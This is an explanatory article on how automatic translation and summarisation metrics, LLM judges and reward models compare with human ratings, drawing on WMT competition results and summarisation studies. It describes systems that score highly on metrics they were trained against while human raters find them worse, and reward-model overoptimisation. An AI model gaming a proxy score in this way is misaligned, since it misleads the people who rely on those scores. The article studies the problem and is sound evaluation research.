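# Text models that beat expert-built systems on automatic metrics but not with human raters

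## What are automatic metrics, LLM judges, win rates and human preference judgments?

Developers of systems that write text, such as machine translators, summarisers and chatbots, measure quality in two ways. They can run an automatic metric, a program that scores each text's quality without a human reader, or they can ask people to rate the texts or choose between them. Metrics cost little to run, so developers also use them while building a system, for instance to select training data or pick the best of several drafts. A system built this way can have a larger advantage over other systems on the metric than in human judgments, and sometimes people see no advantage at all.

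Suppose a company has two ways of translating its product manuals. One is a workflow its translators designed, with a glossary, a drafting step and a revision step. The other is a language model that engineers tuned to score well on a translation metric. On 200 test passages, the model leads by four metric points. The company then shows both versions of each passage, unlabelled, to bilingual readers, who pick the model's version 100 times and the workflow's version 100 times. How well the four-point lead reflects translation quality depends on how the metric is computed and how the engineers used it during training.

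### What goes into an automatic score

Most metrics compute a score from three texts. In *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) write the score as M(x, h(x), r), where x is the input, h(x) is the system's output and r is a reference, usually a version that a person wrote in advance. Some metrics don't use the input, and others don't use the reference.

The oldest metrics in common use count word overlap. BLEU, a translation metric from 2002, measures how many of the output's n-grams (runs of one or more consecutive words) also occur in the reference, and lowers the score of outputs that are too short. If the reference is "the cat sat on the mat" and the output is "the cat lay on the mat", five of the six words match, and so do three of the five two-word runs. ROUGE, the usual metric for summaries, also counts n-gram overlap, and chrF counts overlapping runs of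 characters. A good paraphrase in different words scores poorly on all three. BERTScore reduces this problem by using a language model to turn each word into a vector and pairing words whose vectors are close, so "lay" gets partial credit for matching "sat".

A learned metric is a model trained on human ratings. COMET encodes the source, the translation and the reference, and predicts the rating a person would give. The COMET-22 version was trained on ratings gathered in 2017–2019 at WMT, the yearly machine translation conference and competition, and on one further collection (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). BLEURT uses only the translation and the reference. Google's MetricX predicts an error score, so lower is better.

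Quality estimation metrics score a translation without a reference. CometKiwi takes in only the source and the translation, so it can be used on new text that nobody has translated yet. But Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, point out that a program able to score any output for a given input can also generate text, since one can search for the output with the highest score. They ran such a search on Prism-src, a metric that scores a translation by its log-probability under a translation model. One German test sentence says that a man is not ill and merely has a bad hangover. The German word for hangover also means tomcat, and the search returned a translation in which he has "only one powerful cat". That translation scored −0.4, better than the correct human reference, which scored −1.6.

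An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score a text or pick the better of two. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, print a typical prompt. It contains the source and two translations labelled A and B, and the model must choose the more accurate and natural one or a tie. Verdicts often change when the order of the two texts is swapped, so they run every pair in both orders. The judge doesn't need to be trained on human ratings first, although the underlying model's training data may well have included some.

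A reward model takes a user's request and a response and returns a number that predicts how much people would like the response. Developers usually fit it to a large set of human choices between responses, then train a generator to produce responses that score higher. It has the same form as other learned metrics and differs mostly in breadth, since a reward model for a chatbot has to cover many kinds of task and questions such as when to refuse a request.

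### A shared history

*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) traces automatic metrics and reward models to the same origin. From about 2016, researchers trained translation, captioning and summarisation systems by reinforcement learning, with word-overlap scores as the reward. Some of those systems learned to produce disfluent text that scored well. Metrics that compare meaning reduced this problem, and researchers began trying evaluation metrics of this kind as rewards. BLEURT, for example, was introduced in 2020, tested at WMT, and tried as a reward by 2021. Reinforcement learning from human feedback developed separately, in game playing and robotics in 2017, and reached summarisation in 2020. In Gehrmann's count of citations from 2021 to 2025, fewer than a tenth of the works cited in one field came from the other.

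To show the drawbacks of this separation, Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a three-year-old model with only 550 million parameters, on a reward-model benchmark that involves picking the translation people rated higher. On hard English–Chinese pairs, it was right 86% of the time, against 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. For translations into English, it scored well below GPT-4o, with 59% against 71% from German and 59% against 77% from Chinese. These results are a good reason to test each tool on the other field's benchmarks, but they give little reason to prefer CometKiwi.

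### Ratings and choices by people

Human raters, like LLM judges, either score one text or choose between two. In Direct Assessment, a rater gives each translation a single number. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), experts mark each error and its severity, and a formula turns the marks into a score, generally counting −1 for each minor error and −5 for each major one. Error Span Annotation (ESA) is a cheaper compromise in which the rater marks errors and then sets a score from 0 to 100. For 2026, WMT adopted a variant of ESA that shows three systems' outputs together on the screen.

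Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) designed that variant in *Contrastive ESA* and gave each band of the scale a meaning. A score of 85–100 means the translation needs little or no proofreading, and 45–60 means it is usable only after substantial revision. Two professional translators scoring the same translation differed by 20 points on average when they saw one output at a time, and by 17 when they saw three. A human rating of one text is therefore noisy, and only averages over many texts can separate systems that are close in quality.

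In a pairwise comparison, raters choose the better of two texts, so they don't have to decide what a score of 70 means. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots, works this way. Choosing is simpler than scoring but gives less information, because a reader who finds both answers dreadful still picks a winner. Ratings can always be turned into preferences by taking the higher-rated text as the winner, but turning preferences into ratings requires a further model.

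### Win rate and the Bradley–Terry model

The win rate is the share of comparisons that a system wins against a stated opponent, with ties usually counted as half:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / comparisons

A system with 45 wins, 20 ties and 35 losses has a win rate of 55%, counting each tie as half a win. Some leaderboards also adjust the win rate for answer length. Readers need to know the opponent to interpret a win rate. Zouhar and colleagues note that comparing win rates across different opponents is unfair to a system that happened to face only the best ones.

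The usual remedy is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each system i a strength s_i and sets

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j))

Two systems of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 0.2 gives the stronger system a 55% chance, a gap of 1 gives it 73% and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Analysts choose the strengths that make the observed results most probable, and can then compare systems that were never compared directly. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the two gaps of 1 add up to 2, so the model predicts that A beats C 88% of the time. This assumes that one number per system captures everything readers care about, which fails when A's strong point is accuracy and C's is style. Most reward models use the same formula, with s as the score of a single response, and training adjusts the scores until they predict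 people's choices.

In the translation example, readers split evenly, so the estimated strength gap is zero. A four-point lead on the metric has no fixed equivalent on that scale, so researchers estimate one from past data. For the 2025 competition, Lavie and colleagues found that a lead of 3.0 points on BLEU, or 0.017 on COMET-22, corresponded to an 80% chance that human raters would also find a significant difference. These estimates depend on the systems in the data and may not hold for a system optimised against the metric.

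### How a metric shapes a system

A system is metric-trained if its developers used an automatic metric, an LLM judge or a reward model as a target at some stage. In reinforcement learning, the generator writes samples, the metric scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. In preference optimization, the score only determines which of two outputs is treated as better, and training makes that output more probable relative to the other.

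Metrics can also influence a model before training, when they are used to filter its data. Pombal and colleagues trained copies of a small language model, each on 80,000 translation examples selected from a pool of 10 million using a different quality-estimation metric. On each metric, the highest-scoring model was the one trained on that metric's selection. Filtering also beat random sampling on most of the other metrics, so the gain was probably real, but the scores could not show which filter was best.

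The remaining methods leave the model unchanged and choose among its outputs. Best-of-n generates n texts and keeps the one with the highest score. Reranking is the general term for reordering candidates by a metric. Deutsch and colleagues reranked one German–English system's candidates by COMET-QE, a version of COMET that needs no reference translation, and reached a score of 0.478, compared with 0.347 for the best entry in the 2019 competition. On reference-based metrics, the outputs of their searches were often average or worse. Wu and colleagues use an LLM judge to choose among outputs. Their system drafts each passage eight times, trying to improve on the previous draft each time. The judge compares every pair of drafts in both orders, which takes 56 calls, and the system keeps the draft with the best balance of wins over losses.

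Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding chooses the candidate that most resembles the rest. Given n candidates and a metric u(y, y′) that scores y as if y′ were the reference, the rule is to keep the y for which

(1 / (n − 1)) × Σ u(y, y′), summed over all other candidates y′,

is largest. Take three drafts of a shop notice:

| Draft | Similarity to the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The shop is closed on Sundays. | 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.75 |
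| 2. The shop stays closed on Sundays. | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 3. The shop closes early on Sundays. | 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.55 |

The rule keeps the first draft, and would do so even if the shop did close early, because the calculation uses only the drafts. In practice the consensus is more often right than wrong, and several studies with human raters have found that MBR with a good metric improves translations.

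Using the same metric to then grade the result makes the score unreliable, a problem that Pombal and colleagues call metric interference. They applied MBR with COMET to 20 candidates per sentence from a strong English–Chinese system. The COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4, but chrF fell from 43.2 to 39.8. According to a published conversion table, the COMET gain alone would mean that people prefer the new system more than 90% of the time. Pombal and colleagues consider that figure too high because the table assumes a metric that played no part in producing the text. When a system is optimized heavily enough for a score, quality can stop rising altogether, which researchers call overoptimization.

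### Agreement on systems and agreement on single texts

Researchers validate a metric by comparing its scores with human ones, and there are two ways to do so. For system-level agreement they average each system's scores over all the texts and correlate the averages. For item-level agreement (also "segment-level" or "sample-level") they correlate the systems' scores within each text and average the correlations, as *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) sets out in formulas. The two results can lie far apart. Suppose that people give systems A, B and C the scores 60, 70 and 80 on every one of four texts, and that a metric gives these:

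| | A | B | C | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 40 | 70 | 100 | +1 |
| Text 2 | 40 | 70 | 100 | +1 |
| Text 3 | 80 | 70 | 60 | −1 |
| Text 4 | 80 | 70 | 60 | −1 |
| Average | 60 | 70 | 80 | |

The metric's averages match the human averages exactly, so the system-level correlation is 1. The item-level correlation is 0, because the metric reverses the human order on half of the texts. Its margins are smaller on those texts than on the others, and the errors don't show in the averages.

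Real metrics show a milder form of this. In *Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer* (2022), a study of programs that rewrite casual sentences formally, three style metrics correlated with human judgments at 0.93 to 0.97 across eight systems but at only 0.33 to 0.42 on single sentences. Part of that drop comes from switching from Pearson's r to a version of Kendall's tau, which tends to be lower. System-level correlations can also overstate agreement. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) found that ROUGE's correlation with human judgments was close to zero for pairs of summarisers with the small score differences that are common in practice. Agreement can also vary by task. *NLG Evaluation Metrics Beyond Correlation Analysis* (Ni'mah, Fang and colleagues, 2023) found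 that UniEval, a metric built to match human ratings, correlated with them at 0.34 on summaries but at 0.006 on texts written to a set topic or sentiment.

A leaderboard needs a metric to agree with people about whole systems, but best-of-n and reranking need it to agree with them about single texts, where metrics are weaker. Wu and colleagues tested this with sets of eight translations from the 2025 competition. Kendall's tau between the best learned metric and human ratings was 0.05 for Chinese and 0.09 for Russian, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The LLM judge they adopted reached 0.22 and 0.31. In 20% of the Chinese sets and 36% of the Russian ones, it picked the translation that people had rated highest, compared with 12.5% for a random guess. Noise in the human ratings makes 100% unattainable, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

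### What counts as an expert pipeline

An expert pipeline is a system or workflow that specialists design by their own judgment, without tuning it to the metric used in the evaluation. Examples include professional human translation or writing, and a workflow around a commercial language model if nobody tuned it to that metric. An expert pipeline does not necessarily produce high-quality output. Lavie and colleagues report that in the 2025 competition, human raters put the professional reference translations alone in the top group for five language pairs, but around tenth of 19 for English–Russian.

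It is hard to establish whether a given system meets the definition, because developers rarely disclose that their systems are free of metric tuning. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its automatic ranking might favour entrants that used reranking or MBR. When Lavie and colleagues later wanted a set of untuned systems, they had to infer which ones qualified, and settled mainly on general-purpose language models and public translation services. On that smaller set, COMET-22's system-level agreement with people rose from 0.71 to 0.77, while BLEU's stayed at 0.77. They attribute the rise to the removal of systems tuned against metrics like COMET. That is probably mostly right, but a deliberately limited metric that is given only the translation, and that few developers would tune against, improved even more, from 0.57 to 0.68. Some of the change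 may therefore come from biases that learned metrics share, or from the different mix of systems.

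## What happened when metric-trained translation systems were rated by people?

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), by Yonghui Wu, Mike Schuster and colleagues, describes the neural system that replaced the older engine behind Google Translate. The team trained English–French models on example translations, then added reinforcement learning with a sentence-level variant of BLEU as the reward. This raised BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16. Human raters scored translations of 500 sentences from 0 to 6, and the average went from 4.46 to 4.44. The paper lists several possible reasons the ratings did not improve: the sample was small, a gain of 0.81 BLEU may be too slight for people to notice, and BLEU may not match what readers value.

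The yearly WMT competition gives better evidence, because its organisers evaluate dozens of systems with both automatic metrics and human ratings. In 2024 the translation company Unbabel entered Tower-70B, a language model, and selected its outputs by minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding with a learned metric. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that Tower-70B came first in every automatic ranking but not in every human one.

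### How the 2025 competition ranked systems

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) compared 60 systems. Participating teams contributed 36, and the organisers added the other 24, mostly general-purpose language models. People rated translations of news articles, social media threads, video speech, fiction and a few other kinds of text in 16 language pairs.

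Rating every system by hand would have cost too much, so the organisers first ran an automatic ranking, AutoRank, to decide which ones people would see. For most pairs it combines five scores. Two come from LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, which score each translation without a reference using a prompt called GEMBA-ESA. Two come from the learned metrics MetricX-24 and xCOMET, which use the reference, and one comes from CometKiwi, which doesn't. These scores have different scales, so AutoRank first converts each of them:

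z = (x − median) / (best − 25th percentile)

Here x is one system's average score on the metric, and the other terms are computed from the scores of all the systems. Suppose five systems score 90, 80, 70, 60 and 10. The median is 70 and the 25th percentile is 60, so the converted scores are 0.67, 0.33, 0, −0.33 and −2. Dividing by the full range, from 10 to 90, would have made the other four converted scores closer together because of the one very low score.

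AutoRank then averages the converted scores and rescales the result so that the best system gets 1 and the worst gets N, the number of systems. In a field of more than 40 systems, an AutoRank of 2.5 therefore means that a system's averaged score is less than 4% of the way from the best to the worst, not that the system placed between second and third. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, where nobody has established that the learned metrics and judges work, the organisers used only chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts whole words.

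Human raters evaluated about 18 systems per language pair. Eight of these were the best "constrained" systems, which have fewer than 20 billion parameters and publicly available weights. The others were the highest-ranked of the remaining systems. Systems that were not selected for human rating kept their automatic rank as their official result.

Most of the raters were professional translators or linguists. For six language pairs, including Egyptian Arabic, the organisers hired bilingual native speakers with a good record on the crowdwork platform Toloka. Raters followed the ESA protocol, except for English→Korean and Japanese→Chinese, where they used MQM, in which a perfect score is 0. They rated the half of the test material on which the systems' translations differed most.

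The organisers then ran a significance test on the scores to give each system a range of ranks. A range of 8–12 means the ratings could not reliably separate the system from the others in those places. Systems with overlapping ranges form a cluster.

### Shy-hunyuan-MT against Gemini

Shy-hunyuan-MT (Shy) is a translation model with 7 billion parameters, built on Tencent's Hunyuan model. Its developers trained it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that favours translations scoring above the average of several attempts at the same passage. The reward came from xCOMET-XXL and a GEMBA prompt run on DeepSeek V3. Three of AutoRank's five components closely resembled this reward, because AutoRank used a smaller xCOMET and ran its GEMBA prompts on two other models.

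Shy ranked first on AutoRank in 15 of the 16 pairs, but human raters put it in the top cluster in three: Czech→Ukrainian, English→Italian and English→Korean. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's general-purpose model, was the strongest system in the human evaluation. The organisers ran it with the same simple prompt as the other language models. Among machines, it reached the top cluster in 14 pairs, though in four of those only professional translators ranked above it.

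The outcome varied across five language pairs with English as the source. Each cell gives the AutoRank, the average human score and the range of human ranks. The professional translations have no AutoRank.

| Into | Shy | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 1.0; 79.9; 8–12 | 2.5; 85.8; 2–4 | 89.2; 1 |
| Estonian | 1.0; 70.3; 5–6 | 2.5; 78.8; 2 | 83.1; 1 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1.0; 3.2; 11–16 | 5.8; 60.6; 4 | 78.5; 1 |
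| Korean (MQM) | 1.0; −2.5; 1–3 | 2.7 points lost, see below | −1.9; 1–3 |
| Chinese | 1.0; 88.2; 2–4 | 4.0; 83.8; 6–11 | 82.1; 11–13 |

In Korean, Gemini had an AutoRank of 2.5 and a human score of −2.7, and it shared ranks 1–3 with Shy and the professional translators. In Chinese, raters preferred Shy to both Gemini and the professional translators. In Japanese, they ranked at least six machine systems above AutoRank's top system.

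Gemini's average human score was higher than Shy's in 14 of the 16 language pairs. Much of the difference comes from a few languages. Gemini's lead averaged 3.5 points, excluding the two MQM pairs and three languages where Shy's output was close to unusable (Egyptian Arabic, Bhojpuri and Maasai). Its largest leads among the remaining pairs were 14.4 points in Icelandic, 8.5 in Estonian and 5.9 in Japanese.

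### The wrong kind of Arabic

The Arabic task asked for Egyptian Arabic, but according to Kocmi and colleagues, systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in news and official documents. The most likely reason for Shy's score of 3.2 out of 100 is that raters treated the wrong variety as a failed translation, even though educated Egyptians can read Modern Standard Arabic.

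Other systems showed the same pattern as Shy. Four systems had an AutoRank below 4 in Arabic, and human raters scored none of them above 3.7. GPT-4.1 had an AutoRank of 6.7 and a human score of 77.0, just behind the professional translators. AutoRank did not indicate which systems had followed the instruction, but the human ranking wasn't simply the automatic one reversed, because some systems did badly on both measures.

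CometKiwi could hardly have detected the error, because its input doesn't state the target language. The GEMBA-ESA prompt does name the language, and xCOMET and MetricX had a human reference, yet the combined score still ranked Shy first. In Bhojpuri, AutoRank consisted only of chrF++, which counts shared characters. Shy got a poor 11.5 there and came last with the raters, at 1.7, so chrF++ exposed a failure about as large as the one that the five more sophisticated scores missed in Arabic. But in Maasai, chrF++ ranked Shy first and the raters ranked it sixth, in a field where even the professional translation scored only 9.6.

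### How much the training explains

The competition provides strong evidence that metric training made Shy look better on AutoRank than it was, but little evidence about whether the training made its translations worse.

When presenting the results, Kocmi and colleagues write that the discrepancy "may be due to" Shy's training signal. In their limitations section, they state without qualification that training on metrics gave some models artificially high scores. The stronger wording is probably right about the scores, and it fits the warning about reranking and MBR that the organisers had attached to their preliminary ranking.

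The same pattern as in the main results appears in the test suites, extra sets of difficult texts that other researchers contributed. One consists of Reddit posts full of misspellings and slang, and its makers scored the translations with CometKiwi. Shy came first on it in Russian, Serbian and Icelandic, while Gemini came 13th, 10th and 2nd. Another tests English→Russian systems on 465 hand-written items, each aimed at a particular linguistic difficulty. Gemini shared first place on that suite, and Shy came fifth. The two suites cover different material, so the contrast is only suggestive.

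People would need to rate Shy's output from before and after reinforcement learning to test whether the training harmed its translations, but the competition rated only the finished system. Shy also differs from Gemini in many ways besides its reward. Gemini is far more expensive and reasons before it answers, while Shy has 7 billion parameters and may simply be worse at Icelandic. Raters also watched the original video when they judged speech, while the metrics used only text, and AutoRank covered the whole test set rather than the half that people rated.

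The nearest thing to a before-and-after comparison involves a different model. The organisers entered Command A, a general-purpose model from the company Cohere, and Cohere entered CommandA-WMT, a version that it had tuned for translation and combined with MBR decoding. People rated both in eight language pairs:

| Pair | AutoRank, Command A → CommandA-WMT | Human score, Command A → CommandA-WMT |
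|---|---|---|
| English→Czech | 8.8 → 3.6 | 76.4 → 82.6 |
| English→Italian | 8.4 → 2.6 | 73.2 → 75.5 |
| English→Ukrainian | 7.4 → 3.9 | 84.0 → 86.3 |
| Czech→Ukrainian | 4.6 → 1.3 | 86.4 → 88.7 |
| English→Korean (MQM) | 6.0 → 2.9 | −4.7 → −4.3 |
| English→Maasai | 7.9 → 6.4 | 1.3 → 1.5 |
| Czech→German | 4.8 → 2.1 | 86.8 → 85.6 |
| English→Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 → 4.1 | 74.0 → 34.6 |

AutoRank improved in all eight pairs, while the human score improved in six and fell in two. The two systems' rank ranges did not overlap for three of the six gains and both losses. The human score fell slightly in Czech→German, but in Arabic it fell by more than half, a serious failure that AutoRank did not reflect. The comparison is imperfect because Cohere changed the training, the decoding and the use of reasoning together, and Command A was itself one of AutoRank's two LLM judges. Even so, the results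 fit poorly with the idea that tuning towards metrics usually makes translations worse, since the human score rose in most pairs.

Other entrants that used metrics also got mixed results from human raters. Algharb, a system with 14 billion parameters, picked its outputs with MBR and quality estimation metrics. Raters ranked it alone in first place for English→Chinese and tied for first with Gemini for English→Ukrainian. In2x also used MBR and had one of the best AutoRanks in Japanese, 2.3, but its human rank was only 9–16. A developer's use of a metric is a reason to distrust the system's score on related metrics, but it doesn't show how good the translations are.

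Shy was a strong system for its size. It was the best constrained entry in 10 language pairs, and its average human score beat GPT-4.1's in six of the 15 pairs where people rated both. The official Serbian annotations looked unreliable because they left some nonexistent words unmarked and marked some correct passages as errors, so a translation researcher annotated 40 documents again. Shy scored 85.8 on these, above GPT-4.1 at 82.8 but below the professional translation at 86.9 and Gemini at 87.4. Of the 15 error-free passages in that sample, Gemini had translated seven, Shy five and the professionals three.

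### Against professional translators

The professional translations are the competition's clearest example of an expert pipeline. Shy had a higher average human score than the professional translation in seven of the 15 pairs that included one, and a lower score in eight. Agencies produced the professional versions to a brief, and Kocmi and colleagues note that these didn't necessarily go through the revision that a published novel or a sworn translation would get. Beating them is an achievement, but it doesn't show that a system can beat the best human translators.

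The LLM judges were also a poor guide to the quality of the professional translations. Among the human translations they scored, the Ukrainian one had the highest average, 84.0, but raters placed it only fifth to eighth among the systems. The Icelandic translation averaged 72.9, one of the lowest marks, but raters put it alone in first place, almost 10 points ahead of Gemini. Marks in different languages are not strictly comparable. Still, Command A scored the Icelandic translation 15 points lower than GPT-4.1 did, and its developers had not optimised it for Icelandic or Estonian. Those are two of the languages where Shy fell furthest behind Gemini in the human ratings, so a weak judge may explain part of the mismatch there.

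Human rankings can also change with the raters and the procedure. Zouhar and colleagues had professional translators rate ten of the English→Japanese translations again, on 97 passages from the same competition. When raters saw three versions side by side, Gemini averaged 83.2, Algharb 82.6 and the professional translation 81.3. The professional translation had been alone in first place in the official results. The new sample left out fiction, which may have helped the machines. A lead of three or four points in one campaign is weak evidence of whether professionals or the best systems translate better.

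### What changed in 2026

In 2025, AutoRank not only produced a misleading table but also decided which systems people would rate. In Arabic, Command A had an AutoRank of 8.6 but came third with the raters, and other systems with similar scores may have been left out of the human evaluation. The next competition, WMT26 (2026), also adopted contrastive ESA. Its task page announced that people would rate every system except obviously broken ones, and that the organisers would not publish a preliminary automatic ranking. To limit costs, the organisers planned to use "dynamic sampling", in which weaker systems appear less and less often as the ratings come in.

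The references changed too. According to WMT, the 2026 references, where they exist, are machine translations that people corrected or software selected. This makes the competition cheaper to run in 23 language pairs, but systems are no longer compared with translations that professionals wrote from scratch.

Some developers had seen the limits of metric rewards in their own training. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes Cohere's 2026 entry, whose lead author also helps to organise the competition. One of its five training steps was reinforcement learning with an LLM judge as the reward. The average score from a GEMBA judge barely changed, going from 80.1 to 80.0. Results got worse in a few languages with little training data, which the developers attributed to the judge's weakness in those languages. A short final round of preference optimization, aimed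 at the problem cases, raised the average to 81.8. These scores came from a judge model rather than people, so they can't show how much difference readers would have noticed.

The 2026 human ratings also cast doubt on xCOMET, one half of Shy's old reward. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team, reproduces the competition's figures on how well metrics predicted which systems people preferred across eight language pairs. xCOMET-XXL scored 0.822, where 1 is perfect agreement, below both the much simpler chrF (0.890) and an LLM judge running on Gemini 3.6 Flash (0.924). Entrants tuned on xCOMET may have lowered its score, as tuned systems probably did for COMET-22 in 2025.

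*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that had seven models translate 3,277 documents and used metrics to choose one version of each. The first selector chose a translation in the wrong language in about 145 cases. Of 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, it returned 51 in Russian. Adding a penalty for the wrong language solved that problem. The final selector relied mainly on MetricX, the metric that had agreed best with the 2025 human ratings.

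In human ratings, the entry matched the strongest systems in the competition where the selector had chosen translations from a frontier model, but fell as much as 17 points behind where it had chosen other candidates. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had both supplied candidates, but the selector most often chose those from TranslateGemma, a specialised translation model with 27 billion parameters. In the language pairs with the largest deficits, always using one of the frontier models would probably have earned higher human ratings than choosing the translation with the best MetricX score.

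## Does the same thing happen with summaries, stories and research plans?

The same thing sometimes happens with other kinds of text. In studies of these, people's ratings of models trained on a metric range from a sharp drop in quality to a clear improvement. Several of the studies had people rate the same model before and after that training, a comparison the translation competition mostly could not provide. They offer less evidence about expert-built pipelines, because they mostly compared the models with other language models.

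### Summaries trained on ROUGE

An early and severe case comes from the software company Salesforce. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained three versions of a model that summarises CNN and Daily Mail articles. The first used ordinary supervised training, learning only to predict the next word of the reference summaries. The second started from the first and continued with reinforcement learning on ROUGE-L, a form of ROUGE based on the longest sequence of words that the output and the reference share in order. For each article, the model wrote one summary by random sampling and another by always taking its most probable next word. If the sampled summary had the higher ROUGE-L, training made it more probable. The third version used both objectives at once.

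The team then took 100 test articles and had five workers on the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk rate each summary from 1 to 10, without knowing which model had written it.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The version trained on ROUGE alone had the best scores on both ROUGE measures and the worst human ratings. One of its summaries, of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button, scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1 and ended in fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." The supervised version's summary of the same article was more readable but scored lower, at 41.6. ROUGE counts matching words whether or not they form a sentence, so a string of likely words can raise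 the score.

Adding the supervised objective back removed most of the fragments, because that objective penalises improbable sequences of words, but the output did not always make sense. The combined version wrote that Button "was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", which is grammatical but garbles the article. Its gains of about 0.3 points over supervised training are small enough that, with 100 articles, they could be noise. The 2.6-point loss of readability from training on ROUGE alone is hard to attribute to noise. Google's 2016 translation system had combined BLEU with supervised training in a similar way, and its human ratings stayed flat.

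The references were also a problem. When OpenAI's raters later scored summaries from the same news collection on a 7-point scale, the references averaged 5.54 and the first three sentences of the article averaged 6.23. Some of that gap was due to length. The three sentences were about 50% longer, and adjusting for this lowers their score to 5.68. OpenAI's researchers reviewed 143 of these comparisons and found 20 in which raters had scored the opening sentences at least three points higher. Thirteen of those 20 references left out a key point, often because the news sites had written them for readers who had already seen the headline, and ten contained information that wasn't in the article. Even a model that matched these references perfectly would have given readers something slightly worse than the article's first three sentences.

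### Summaries trained on predicted preferences

The OpenAI ratings come from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which replaced ROUGE with a reward model. The project used Reddit posts that included the poster's own short summary. Contractors, whom the researchers trained and monitored closely, made about 65,000 comparisons between pairs of summaries. On a subset that researchers also labelled, contractors agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

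The team fitted a reward model to these choices and trained the summariser to maximise

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here r is the reward model's score for summary y of post x, π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to y, and π₀ is the probability under the supervised model it started from. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If training makes a summary 100 times as probable, the logarithm is 4.6, and with β at 0.05 the penalty is 0.23. The average of this logarithm over the trained model's own summaries is the KL divergence, so a smaller β lets the model move further from the starting model.

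Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those Reddit users wrote for their own posts 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. They preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter version about 65% of the time, even after an adjustment for their greater length. The models trained on human feedback had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the supervised ones, even though raters found their summaries much better. This is the reverse of what happened at Salesforce.

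Stiennon and colleagues also compared ROUGE with three reward models using best-of-n selection. For each post, they sampled up to 2,048 summaries from one supervised model, picked the one that ROUGE or a reward model scored highest, and asked people to compare it with the reference. As the number of samples grew, human preference for the ROUGE selections peaked sooner and at a much lower level than for any of the reward models' selections. ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It agreed with raters on about 57% of pairs written by the supervised models, but on only about 50%, or chance level, of pairs written by the model trained on human feedback. The reward models still agreed with raters on 62% of those pairs.

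A reward model can fail too if a model is optimised too hard against it. In another experiment the team varied β to produce a series of models, each optimised harder than the last against the same early reward model. Light optimisation gave summaries that people liked more. With heavier optimisation, the reward model predicted further gains while people's preference fell. The paper's samples from the heavily optimised end have a KL divergence of 250, compared with 14 and 18 for the two final models. A human study of the same method could therefore have come out well or badly depending on how hard the researchers optimised.

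They also kept updating the reward model. The final version's data included about 8,700 comparisons between summaries from models already trained against the previous version, so people had judged the kind of text that optimisation produces. Neither ROUGE nor a fixed set of old ratings can provide those judgements.

### Research plans graded by rubric

The strongest recent case of a gain on automatic metrics that also held up with human raters involves plans for machine-learning research. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, used language models to extract a research goal and ten grading criteria from each of 6,872 published papers. One goal was to design a system that rewrites software documentation so that language models can use the tools it describes. Its criteria included requirements stated in the goal, such as full automation, and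 others that the goal didn't mention but a good plan would need, such as a rule for when to stop rewriting.

Qwen3-30B, the model in training, was given only the goal. A frozen copy graded its plans using the criteria and a reference solution, which made grading easier than planning. The grader counted a criterion as met only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines, including specificity, sound reasoning and economy of cost and effort. The reward was the share of criteria met, minus 1 if the plan ran over 750 words. The researchers added the word limit because early runs had produced much longer plans.

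For the human study, they recruited 25 machine-learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners. Three experts compared the plans from before and after training for each of 100 new goals, with 45 minutes allotted to every comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, and its average score was 7.89 out of 10, up from 7.31. Their answers to more specific questions were less uniform:

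| Question | Share choosing the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Which addresses the requirements better? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which is sounder? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to execute? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

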